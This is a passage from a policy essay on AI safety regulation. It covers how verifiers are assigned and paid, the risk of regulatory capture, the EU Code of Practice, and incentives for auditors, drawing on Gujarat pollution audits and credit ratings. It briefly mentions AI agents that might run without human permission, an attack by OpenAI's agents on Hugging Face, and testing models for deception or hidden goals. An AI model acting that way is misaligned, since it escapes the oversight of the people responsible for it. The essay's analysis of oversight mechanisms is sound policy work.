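Taking away a licence may also be difficult. Scholl notes that accountants for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. If Fathom is right that only a handful of organisations can do this work, California would face the same problem. Closing Birch could leave Oxbow and several other developers with no verifier, and the state would then have to halt their releases or let them continue unchecked.

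Having officials assign the verifiers would stop Oxbow from shopping around. Scholl objects that random assignment would also end the competition that is supposed to improve safety testing, because a better verifier would get no more work than a worse one. But officials don't have to assign verifiers at random. They could plant known weaknesses in a test model and give more work to the verifiers that found them. Alder and Birch would still compete, but for the state's approval instead of Oxbow's.

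Scholl's objection is therefore very strong against an optional scheme in which developers choose their verifiers, such as SB 813 as enacted. It is weaker against the mandatory system in the November report, provided officials assign the work and can tell good testing from bad. Such a system would resemble a government agency with private contractors more than the market that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

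The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent clearinghouse accredit and fund evaluators. That could also reduce developers' influence over their reviewers, but somebody would have to decide who ran the clearinghouse and which interests they represented.

### What a multi-stakeholder board adds

A multi-stakeholder body is one way to share that control. Companies, researchers, civil society groups and sometimes officials make decisions together, so none of them can write the rules alone. Such a body could run a clearinghouse, govern a verifier or advise the state on the standards that verifiers apply.

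The strongest reason to use a multi-stakeholder board is legitimacy. Deciding what chance of a catastrophe is acceptable isn't a purely technical matter, and people who would suffer the harm have a good claim to take part. A board could also bring together knowledge that no single member has. Oxbow's engineers know what their filter can block, a biologist knows which blocked steps matter most, and a consumer group may ask why the public should accept the remaining risk. Critics who helped set a limit may also be less likely to dismiss it as the industry's own rule.

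Equal seats don't give members equal influence, though. Oxbow could send several full-time employees to every meeting, with draft rules and test results that nobody else has seen. A small charity might send one person who has other work to do. If the charity can't check Oxbow's claim that a stricter filter would be impossible, it has to accept the claim or oppose it without evidence. Paying civil society members and giving them their own technical advisers would help, but the companies would still have better information about their own models.

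Members with less influence may also leave. In 2014, a US Commerce Department agency convened companies and privacy groups to write guidelines for facial recognition. Nine privacy groups walked out the following year because industry representatives wouldn't agree that a company should need permission to identify a stranger on the street. The remaining participants finished the guidelines in 2016, but without those groups the guidelines lacked much of the legitimacy the process was meant to provide.

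A board that needs everyone's agreement can also take years to decide, which suits members who would prefer no rule. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, formed a group in 2011 to decide how websites should respond when users asked not to be tracked. Advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates could not agree on what the request should mean, and the group closed in 2019 without a standard the industry would adopt. A frontier developer that released a major model every 110 days would release more than 20 in that time.

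Majority voting would be faster, but companies or their critics could then be outvoted on every important question. A deadline might work better. If the board had not agreed on a filter standard within six months, a state agency could set one. Oxbow would then have a reason to compromise, because delay would no longer keep the old rule in place. Even with a deadline, a board is better suited to setting general limits than to deciding whether Oxbow can release a particular model next week.

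SB 813 avoids deadlock by giving final decisions to the Government Operations Agency, with working groups advising it. The law requires those groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. It allows the agency to consult unions, consumer organisations and other civil society groups, but doesn't guarantee them a place. McNerney has since called on governments and companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If the companies create the committees, they may also decide who else sits on them.

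## How far incumbent firms should help write the standards

Incumbent frontier developers know things about their models that rule-makers need, which is a good reason to give their engineers a place in groups like those SB 813 sets up. But these companies will also have to pass whatever test the rule-makers choose.

Suppose a state proposes the 1 in 10,000 limit on a persistent novice's chance of getting useful help with a biological weapon, and Oxbow objects that it would be very hard to check. To be 95 percent confident that the filter met the limit, a tester would need to simulate about 30,000 independent attackers and see them all fail. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of that happening would be about 5 percent (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). Oxbow suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000, which would take only about 3,000 simulated attackers to check.

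Oxbow's arithmetic is right, and officials who had never run such a test might not have thought of it. The suggestion would also let Oxbow's filter fail ten times as often. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes the general problem that policymakers who know they lack expertise go to the people who have it, and that in AI those people mostly work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. Excluding the companies would leave officials to find the measurement problem themselves, perhaps after the rule had taken effect.

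### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules, or their enforcement, to serve its own interest instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971. Companies have good reason to seek regulation, because a government can do things for them that they can't do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Stigler expected them to get their way because a few companies with a lot at stake can organise much more easily than millions of people who each have little at stake. He found, for example, that American states in the 1930s tended to set lower weight limits for trucks where railways mostly made short hauls and so competed directly with trucks.

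The same imbalance could affect a rule about AI filters. Suppose a strict rule would cost five developers $50 million each and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $2 each. The rule would be worth having, because it would cost $250 million in total and save $600 million. Each developer would still be willing to spend $1 million to defeat it, but hardly anyone would take an afternoon to defend it when they stood to lose only $2.

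In Stigler's account, incumbents want strict rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. Later researchers extended the idea to companies that want weak rules, or none. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both at Harvard, accept that capture happens but think scholars diagnose it too easily. In particular, they criticise Stigler's practice of inferring a rule's purpose from who benefited.

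In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railways' views and would protect them from harsher laws. The letter shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected the railways to capture the commission, though scholars have often quoted it as proof that they did.

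Carpenter and Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, set a stricter test for capture. A critic has to show that regulation has consistently or repeatedly moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended and caused the shift. The public interest is hard to define, so Carpenter suggests in the economics publication ProMarket that one way to identify it is to look at the purposes written into statutes. He also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong.

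If the state adopted Oxbow's limit of 1 in 1,000, that single decision wouldn't meet the test, because the state might have accepted the objection about measurement on its merits. Critics would need evidence that the state changed the rule because of pressure from Oxbow, and that this kept happening.

This is a sensible test for accusing someone of capture, but it is too demanding for taking precautions. Companies rarely record their intentions where outsiders can read them, and a pattern takes years to appear. A legislature can limit companies' influence over a standard without proving that they have abused it, just as a court can remove a judge from a relative's case without proving bias.

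### Lobbying, information and jobs

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews about how the industry influences American policy. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then employed by a developer of general-purpose AI. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

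Lobbying, which includes private meetings, dinners and formal submissions, is the most familiar channel of influence, and experts in 13 interviews considered it important. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2023. Companies and their executives also spend money on elections, sometimes on opposing sides. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want more safeguards.

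Control of information is harder to see. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies influence which questions policymakers consider. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have the best statistics. If officials spend a month debating whether to simulate 3,000 attackers or 30,000, for example, they may never ask whether a 1 in 10,000 chance that an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon is acceptable.

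A voluntary policy can also become the starting point for a law. In early 2024, interviewees worried that documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for regulation. California and New York have since built their laws around frameworks that developers write for themselves. The interviewees were right that company policies would become the template, though that choice may have been reasonable given how little anyone else knew.

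Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. But in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They sorted the ways of capturing AI regulation into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Their count shows that journalists often report attempts at influence, and that companies often justify these attempts by warning that regulation will stifle innovation, but it doesn't show how often the attempts worked. The interviews aren't decisive either, because the sample was small and not random, and they took place before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws.

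In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with nearly ten for a university comment of the same length. Businesses also cited far more websites than research articles. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control the information officials receive.

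This is good evidence about what companies put in their comments, but the study left out attached reports, where a company might put its own technical evidence. It also couldn't cover private meetings. If companies do most of their persuading in private, we would expect their public comments to be thin.

Companies can also influence the research that others cite. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to an article calling for science-based AI policy, in which five of the 17 authors had business affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. Their arguments might still have been sound, but without the disclosure, a policymaker would have had no reason to check them with extra care.

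The third channel is the movement of staff between companies and rule-making. Two recent cases involve people who advised on public policy before joining a developer:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, co-led the 2025 study that informed SB 53. In January 2026 he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic's public-benefit mission, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. On August 4 Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, as Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.
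- Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He announced that he would join OpenAI on July 6, 2026, to lead a team working on frontier AI policy, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*.

Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice, and Ball advised on it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues disclose both men's new employers. Another of the report's writers, Michael Chen, has moved to the California government office that receives developers' reports of safety incidents.

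People who hope to work for an AI developer may become reluctant to offend one, even if nobody asks them to hold back. But a later job doesn't show that earlier advice was slanted, and government would know less about AI if nobody could move between it and industry. Ethics rules can make officials wait before they take a job in the industry they oversaw, but these rules may not cover outside experts who write a report for a governor. Those experts could at least disclose any job discussions with developers while the work is under way.

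### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is the most elaborate attempt so far to use companies' knowledge without letting them write the rules. The AI Act allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up the Code, while researchers, civil society groups and other companies may "support" the process. Nearly 1,000 participants joined when the work began in September 2024. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, with the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the chairs. The experts wrote the text, and the other participants could comment on it.

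Developers had an advantage over other participants because the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. Oxbow could have used one to explain why a 1 in 10,000 limit was hard to test, while a biosecurity charity that disagreed would have had to make its case in writing or at a much larger meeting.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks developers would have to address. The third moved it to a list of additional risks developers could consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process, complaining that the draft did too little to protect reliable information.

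In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued that developers had used their privileged access through the workshops to weaken the Code. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start, saying that the Code was addressed mainly to developers, and had promised to share minutes with the other participants. When it published the final Code in July 2025, it stressed that independent experts had written it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

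The Commission's reply shows that the process was broad, but it doesn't fully answer a complaint about unequal access. A charity that reads the minutes learns what Oxbow argued only after the meeting, too late to question Oxbow's engineers in person. The chairs also published no draft between March and July, so outsiders couldn't follow the last four months of changes as they happened.

Still, the evidence doesn't establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's test. Other EU laws also cover discrimination, so the chairs may have had a good reason to focus the Code on other dangers. The final text partly answered the critics by requiring developers to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Not every company got what it wanted either, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. But a company's complaints can be tactical, so they are weak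 evidence that the Code is strict.

The developers' greatest advantage may have come before any of these changes. The first draft already relied on each company to write its own safety framework, and the final Code lets each company set and justify its own limit on acceptable risk. Comparing drafts can't show whether developers influenced that approach, because it was there from the start. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said similarly that the stage before drafting may matter most in legislation, because it fixes what the law will look like.

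### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that the federal government should make the rules. Anthropic offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to rely less on penalties before any harm had occurred, arguing that nobody yet knew enough to prescribe good safety practices. After lawmakers made several of the changes, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

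Anthropic's request resembles Oxbow's. Its reason was plausible because the science was immature, but the amendments also reduced what California could do to Anthropic. In return, the bill's supporters got a qualified endorsement from a leading developer, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic endorsed California's next attempt, SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under the EU's Code. New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated a rewrite that resembled SB 53 and left out that prohibition. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support when she signed the act that December, while also calling for federal legislation.

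California and New York both considered a general duty that would have let someone challenge a weak safety plan, and both ended up with laws that mainly require developers to publish a plan and follow it. Carpenter and Moss would want to examine this kind of repeated shift towards the industry's interest. It doesn't prove that companies influenced the outcome, because Hochul could have wanted to match California's law for its own sake, and Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. To show influence, a critic would need records of what the companies asked for and how the governors' offices responded.

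OpenAI's position on the federal FRONTIER Act is hard to explain as regulatory capture alone. The company supports outside review of whether safety plans are adequate, which neither California nor New York requires, though it hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But when OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, 2026, it also proposed that leading developers work together on industry standards. If the mandatory review used those standards, OpenAI would face a stricter review under standards it had helped write.

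The White House has considered involving companies even earlier. In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the administration was weighing an executive order to create a working group of industry executives and government officials. The group would develop ways for the government to examine new models before release, possibly under the supervision of the National Security Agency and other security offices. A bad result wouldn't necessarily stop a release. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed with the companies under review wouldn't be independent enough.

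Her objection is strongest if the executives help decide what counts as a dangerous result or what the government does about one, and weaker if they only explain how officials could test an unreleased model without exposing it to thieves. The reported plan didn't separate those jobs. Neither does the White House Accord of September 2026, which leaves the companies that signed it to develop the standards together.

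### How to use the companies' knowledge

Publishing every comment and draft is the cheapest safeguard. If Oxbow had to publicly request its limit of 1 in 1,000, an independent statistician could reply that automated attackers might make it affordable to run 30,000 tests. Publication works best when rule-makers also disclose their private meetings and explain why they accepted or rejected each proposal. Publication does little if Oxbow's critics have no one available to read the documents.

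Independent chairs help because they can reject a bad argument without losing a customer or a vote. But chairs who can't run their own tests may have to take Oxbow's word that a stricter limit is impossible. The EU's experience suggests that chairs should let critics attend at least part of any meeting with developers, except during discussions of security or trade secrets.

Balanced seats stop one industry from outvoting everyone else, but companies can dominate in other ways. *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023) reports interviews about the expert groups that advise EU institutions. In some groups, industry representatives helped draft the agenda for important events and had too large a share of the vote on the year's priorities. In one group, they came to a meeting and listened but refused to answer questions. A standards body could require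 members to answer reasonable questions in order to keep their seats.

Reducing developers' influence over the standards would still leave participants with interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that many other groups could try to sway a central AI regulator. Lawyers, media companies and healthcare businesses may see AI as a threat to their income. A rule-maker should therefore ask every participant to declare its interests, and should be as sceptical of a hospital association's safety argument as of a developer's.

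California's November 2026 report recommends that the state set a minimum standard. This approach deals most directly with the conflict of interest, because companies would advise only on how to measure the risk, not on how much risk to accept. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, welcomed the recommendation in a statement collected in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

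The state would still have to watch how companies influence the measurement. If Oxbow persuaded the state to simulate only attackers who give up after three attempts, the limit could stay at 1 in 10,000 but protect almost nobody. The people who check the test method should therefore be able to repeat Oxbow's experiments and shouldn't depend on Oxbow for work.

With these safeguards in place, incumbents could supply data, criticise drafts, propose tests and warn officials about rules that would backfire. They shouldn't have a veto or a controlling vote on the acceptable level of risk, and they shouldn't meet the drafters in private without a public record.

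The same records would help distinguish useful advice from capture. A company's advice is more likely to be useful if the company accepts a solution that fixes the problem it raised without weakening the protection. Suppose the state answered Oxbow by keeping the limit of 1 in 10,000 and paying for automated tests with 30,000 simulated attackers. If Oxbow agreed, its objection was probably about measurement. If it gave a new reason for 1 in 1,000, officials should suspect that it wanted the weaker limit all along.

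The pattern over many decisions would reveal more. Suppose the state adopted 20 of Oxbow's proposals over five years, and specialists with no stake in the outcome judged each one without knowing who had made it. If they supported 17, including some that made the standard stricter, Oxbow was mostly giving good advice. The case for capture would be strong if they supported only four and the other 16 all made the standard easier to meet, especially if the drafts had changed soon after private meetings with Oxbow.

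## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

A developer with no say over the standard can still influence a review's result if it chooses and pays the reviewer. Both the White House Accord and California's SB 813 rely on this company-pays model.

### When leniency pays

A lenient reviewer improves its chance of future work but risks exposure. In money terms, leniency pays when

r × F > p × L

Here r is the amount by which leniency raises the chance that the client rehires the reviewer, and F is the value of the future fees. p is the chance that somebody exposes the leniency, and L is what the reviewer would then lose in fines, clients or its licence.

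Nobody has measured these quantities for AI reviewers, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the verifier Birch discovers that a persistent user can get past Oxbow's filter. If Birch understates the problem, Oxbow is 30 percentage points more likely to rehire it (r = 0.3) for work worth $10 million. Birch has a 5 percent chance of being found out (p = 0.05), which would cost it $20 million. Understating the problem therefore brings Birch an expected gain of $3 million and an expected loss of $1 million.

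If a state agency assigned verifiers at random, pleasing Oxbow would no longer bring Birch any work, and r would fall to zero. The agency could instead let Oxbow choose its verifier but repeat one review in five without warning. If repeating a lenient review always exposed it, p would rise to 24 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8).

| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxbow chooses the verifier | $3 million | $1 million |
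| The state assigns the verifier at random | $0 | $1 million |
| Oxbow chooses, and the state re-checks one review in five | $3 million | $4.8 million |
| The state assigns and re-checks | $0 | $4.8 million |

The re-checks have to be good, though. If they exposed only half of the lenient reviews they covered, p would be 14.5 percent and the expected loss $2.9 million, so leniency would still be slightly profitable. Under random assignment, Birch could still save money by doing less work. If skipping a month of attacks on the filter saved it $2 million, that would be worth a 5 percent risk of losing $20 million. Re-checks would deter this too, so the two remedies work better together.

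The financial incentive to be lenient is stronger if nobody repeats the reviews and only a catastrophe could expose a bad one. With a 1 percent chance of exposure, Birch's expected loss would be $200,000, and leniency would pay if it raised the chance of rehire by more than 2 percentage points.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the reviewer comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where a regulator tried extra factory inspections. The same four economists ran a second experiment there at the same time, on private auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the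 state regulator.

The system had sensible safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

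The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
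- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of those plants without warning their auditors.

Auditors under the old system often reported false readings. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where a false number attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

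The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors joining the scheme can't easily explain the improvement. Earlier research on accountants had suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial even if they try. In Gujarat, at least, different incentives made the same firms much more honest. Some false reporting continued, as 39 percent of the particle readings under the new system were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

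Pollution also fell, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings roughly halves the effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had a history of violations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

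The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The paper tentatively estimates that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution.

### From 473 plants to five developers

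The experiment shows that a company-pays system can produce worthless reports even when auditors need qualifications and can lose their certificates, and that a regulator can fix much of the problem without replacing the auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply as soon as auditors' pay depended on accuracy. Tentative evidence also suggests that after the colleges re-checked one of an audit firm's clients, the firm reported more accurately on plants in the old system. These are only clues, because neither comes from a randomised comparison. The researchers doubt that paying auditors from a central pool would have worked by itself, because plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor.

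The new system also depended on two people with the same equipment getting the same reading. Reviewers of safety plans can reproduce each other's findings on some facts. If Birch reported that Oxbow's specialists had a month to attack the filter, a second team could read the access logs and find that they had four days. But a second team might honestly disagree with Birch's conclusion that the filter was strong enough, and the agency couldn't tell whether Birch had been lenient. Linking Birch's pay to agreement with the second team could then do harm, because Birch would earn most by guessing that team's conclusion.

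A reviewer of AI safety plans can also be lenient without writing anything false. Gujarat's auditors had to report a number for each pollutant, but Birch could choose an easy test, report the result accurately and describe a serious weakness as an "area for improvement". A re-check that repeated Birch's test would confirm the result. To detect the leniency, the second team would have to design its own test, which takes longer and costs more than measuring smoke.

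The number of auditors and clients also matters. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of plants, so an auditor that lost one client could find another. With about five frontier developers and a few qualified verifiers, Birch would keep getting the same clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit frontier AI. They also expect a good reputation to be worth more in a market with few firms, but say recent American experience shows that even very concentrated markets need oversight.

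### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of a concentrated market that failed. Banks paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate packages of mortgages, and many packages with the top rating later collapsed. Scholl mainly blames the payment model. He argues that if an agency's analyst refused to give a top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor, and that any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later and be too small to threaten the agency's survival.

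Other explanations put less weight on who paid. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at the same time. The agencies had charged bond sellers since the 1970s, and their ratings of ordinary company bonds had not failed on this scale. Financial rules also gave investors a reason to want top ratings, whoever paid for them. Several large banks kept some of the packages and lost heavily, which suggests they partly believed the ratings.

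Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that the models were not the only cause of inaccurate credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex packages of debt more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

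So the payment model probably distorted ratings, but neither study shows how much of the 2008 collapse it caused, and the second study covered companies, not packages of mortgages. Frontier AI developers often choose their reviewers, and nobody has a proven way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Credit ratings had the same two weaknesses. Changing who pays the reviewers would help only with the first weakness.

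In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies requiring upfront payment for ratings. SB 813 similarly prohibits payment that depends on a review's result. These rules stop a client from withholding a fee after an unwelcome finding, but the client can still hire a different reviewer next time.

### Where AI reviewers get their money

METR, a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage and has since investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR lists foundations, individuals and UK AISI among its supporters, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, but it uses a "significant" amount of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models.

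METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Refusing this money can make it harder to hire, because METR competes with those developers for staff and Barnes described recruitment as partly constrained by fundraising.

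Refusing the companies' money hasn't freed METR from the need to stay on good terms with them. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, and they had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is nevertheless candid about the concessions METR made:

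- A company could quietly withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information.
- Companies could remove confidential details, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR says it made the first two concessions because it needs strong working relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and a careful reviewer might leave out a weak claim about any company. Still, METR had little to gain from admitting this, which makes it good evidence that the pressure is real. Jefferson Public Radio reports that other evaluators told Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

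F in the calculation therefore has to include the value of future access as well as future fees. If Oxbow stopped admitting METR, METR would lose no fee from Oxbow but might have nothing to review. Paying reviewers from an independent fund wouldn't remove this pressure unless Oxbow also had to let them in.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive people or pursue hidden goals, by contrast generally asks clients to pay the market price. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay if evaluation is to become a mature industry. Apollo's rules prohibit it from accepting fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on that company's evaluation.

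These are good rules, but Apollo's business has since become more complicated. In January 2026 it announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It said that it would be hard to meet demand for its work as a nonprofit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI coding agents. It wants to sell first to companies at the forefront of building or using such agents, and these could include developers whose models it evaluates.

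Suppose Oxbow might buy $15 million of monitoring tools from a reviewer over the next few years, as well as $10 million of reviews. F would rise from $10 million to $25 million, and with the other numbers unchanged, leniency would be worth $7.5 million to the reviewer instead of $3 million. Recusing individual employees wouldn't help, because the reviewer's whole company would have a financial interest in the sale. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of both the company and its funders and can put the mission first. That director has a duty to object, although the other two could presumably outvote them.

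### Which rules change the incentive

AB 1405, California's law on AI auditors, deals mainly with interests other than the fee. Mondaq reports that an auditor can't do a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't evaluate its own earlier work. These rules could stop a reviewer from auditing Oxbow after selling it a monitoring tool. An auditor that breaks them can lose its place on the state's register and face referral to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing are treated as already meeting certain independence requirements, and California's accountancy board coordinates enforcement for them.

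An auditor's ordinary fee can't count as a prohibited interest, because then no company could hire an auditor. AB 1405 therefore does almost nothing about Birch's hope of being rehired. Gujarat's old system also had rules on qualifications, rotation and false reports, but they achieved little while the plants chose and paid their auditors.

Cooling-off periods restrict when people can move between AI companies and their reviewers. Under AB 1405, someone who was responsible for Oxbow's filter in the past 12 months can't help to audit it. According to a CalMatters summary from before the bill became law, auditors also couldn't negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while working on its audit. But a reviewer could still apply to Oxbow as soon as the audit ended. A waiting period of a year or two would give reviewers less reason to write a lenient report in the hope of being hired.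 It would also discourage specialists from becoming reviewers, which is a serious drawback when so few people can do the work.

Reviewers who own shares in a developer have a conflict of interest even if the state assigns them. If a partner at a reviewing firm held $2 million of the developer's shares and a harsh report cut the share price by 10 percent, the partner would lose $200,000. A ban on owning shares costs little and is hard to object to, but it should also cover promises of future shares and the holdings of close family.

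Limits on income from one client could backfire in such a small market. Under a 20 percent limit, a verifier that reviewed only frontier developers would need all five as clients, each paying the same amount. If it lost Oxbow, the other four would each supply 25 percent of its income, in breach of the limit, so the rule would make it more afraid of losing Oxbow. A large accounting firm could meet the limit easily because it has thousands of other clients, but it might also want to sell Oxbow tax advice. A workable limit would count all income from Oxbow, including fees for that advice, and give a verifier time to adjust after losing a client.

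After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created an oversight board for auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors.

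A pooled levy would separate the reviewer's pay from the client. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to put money into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. But if Oxbow chose its own verifier, Birch would still have to please Oxbow to get money from the fund. The fund would also have to pay enough for a proper review to avoid the problem in Gujarat, where the 24,000-rupee price of an audit was lower than the cost of the work.

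Having the state assign verifiers, one of the options in California's November report, would directly reduce a company's control over whether its verifier is rehired. Oxbow might have a good reason to reject a particular verifier, for instance if its staff had recently worked for a competitor. The agency could rule on such objections. If Oxbow could instead strike one name from a list of three without the agency's approval, every verifier would have an incentive to avoid seeming the strictest.

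A single three-year assignment would give Birch time to learn Oxbow's systems without letting it compete for a renewal. Oxbow would also have to wait after the assignment before hiring Birch for anything else, because otherwise it could promise Birch future work as a reward. Adding surprise re-checks and an adequate fee paid from a levy would bring this arrangement close to the package that worked in Gujarat.

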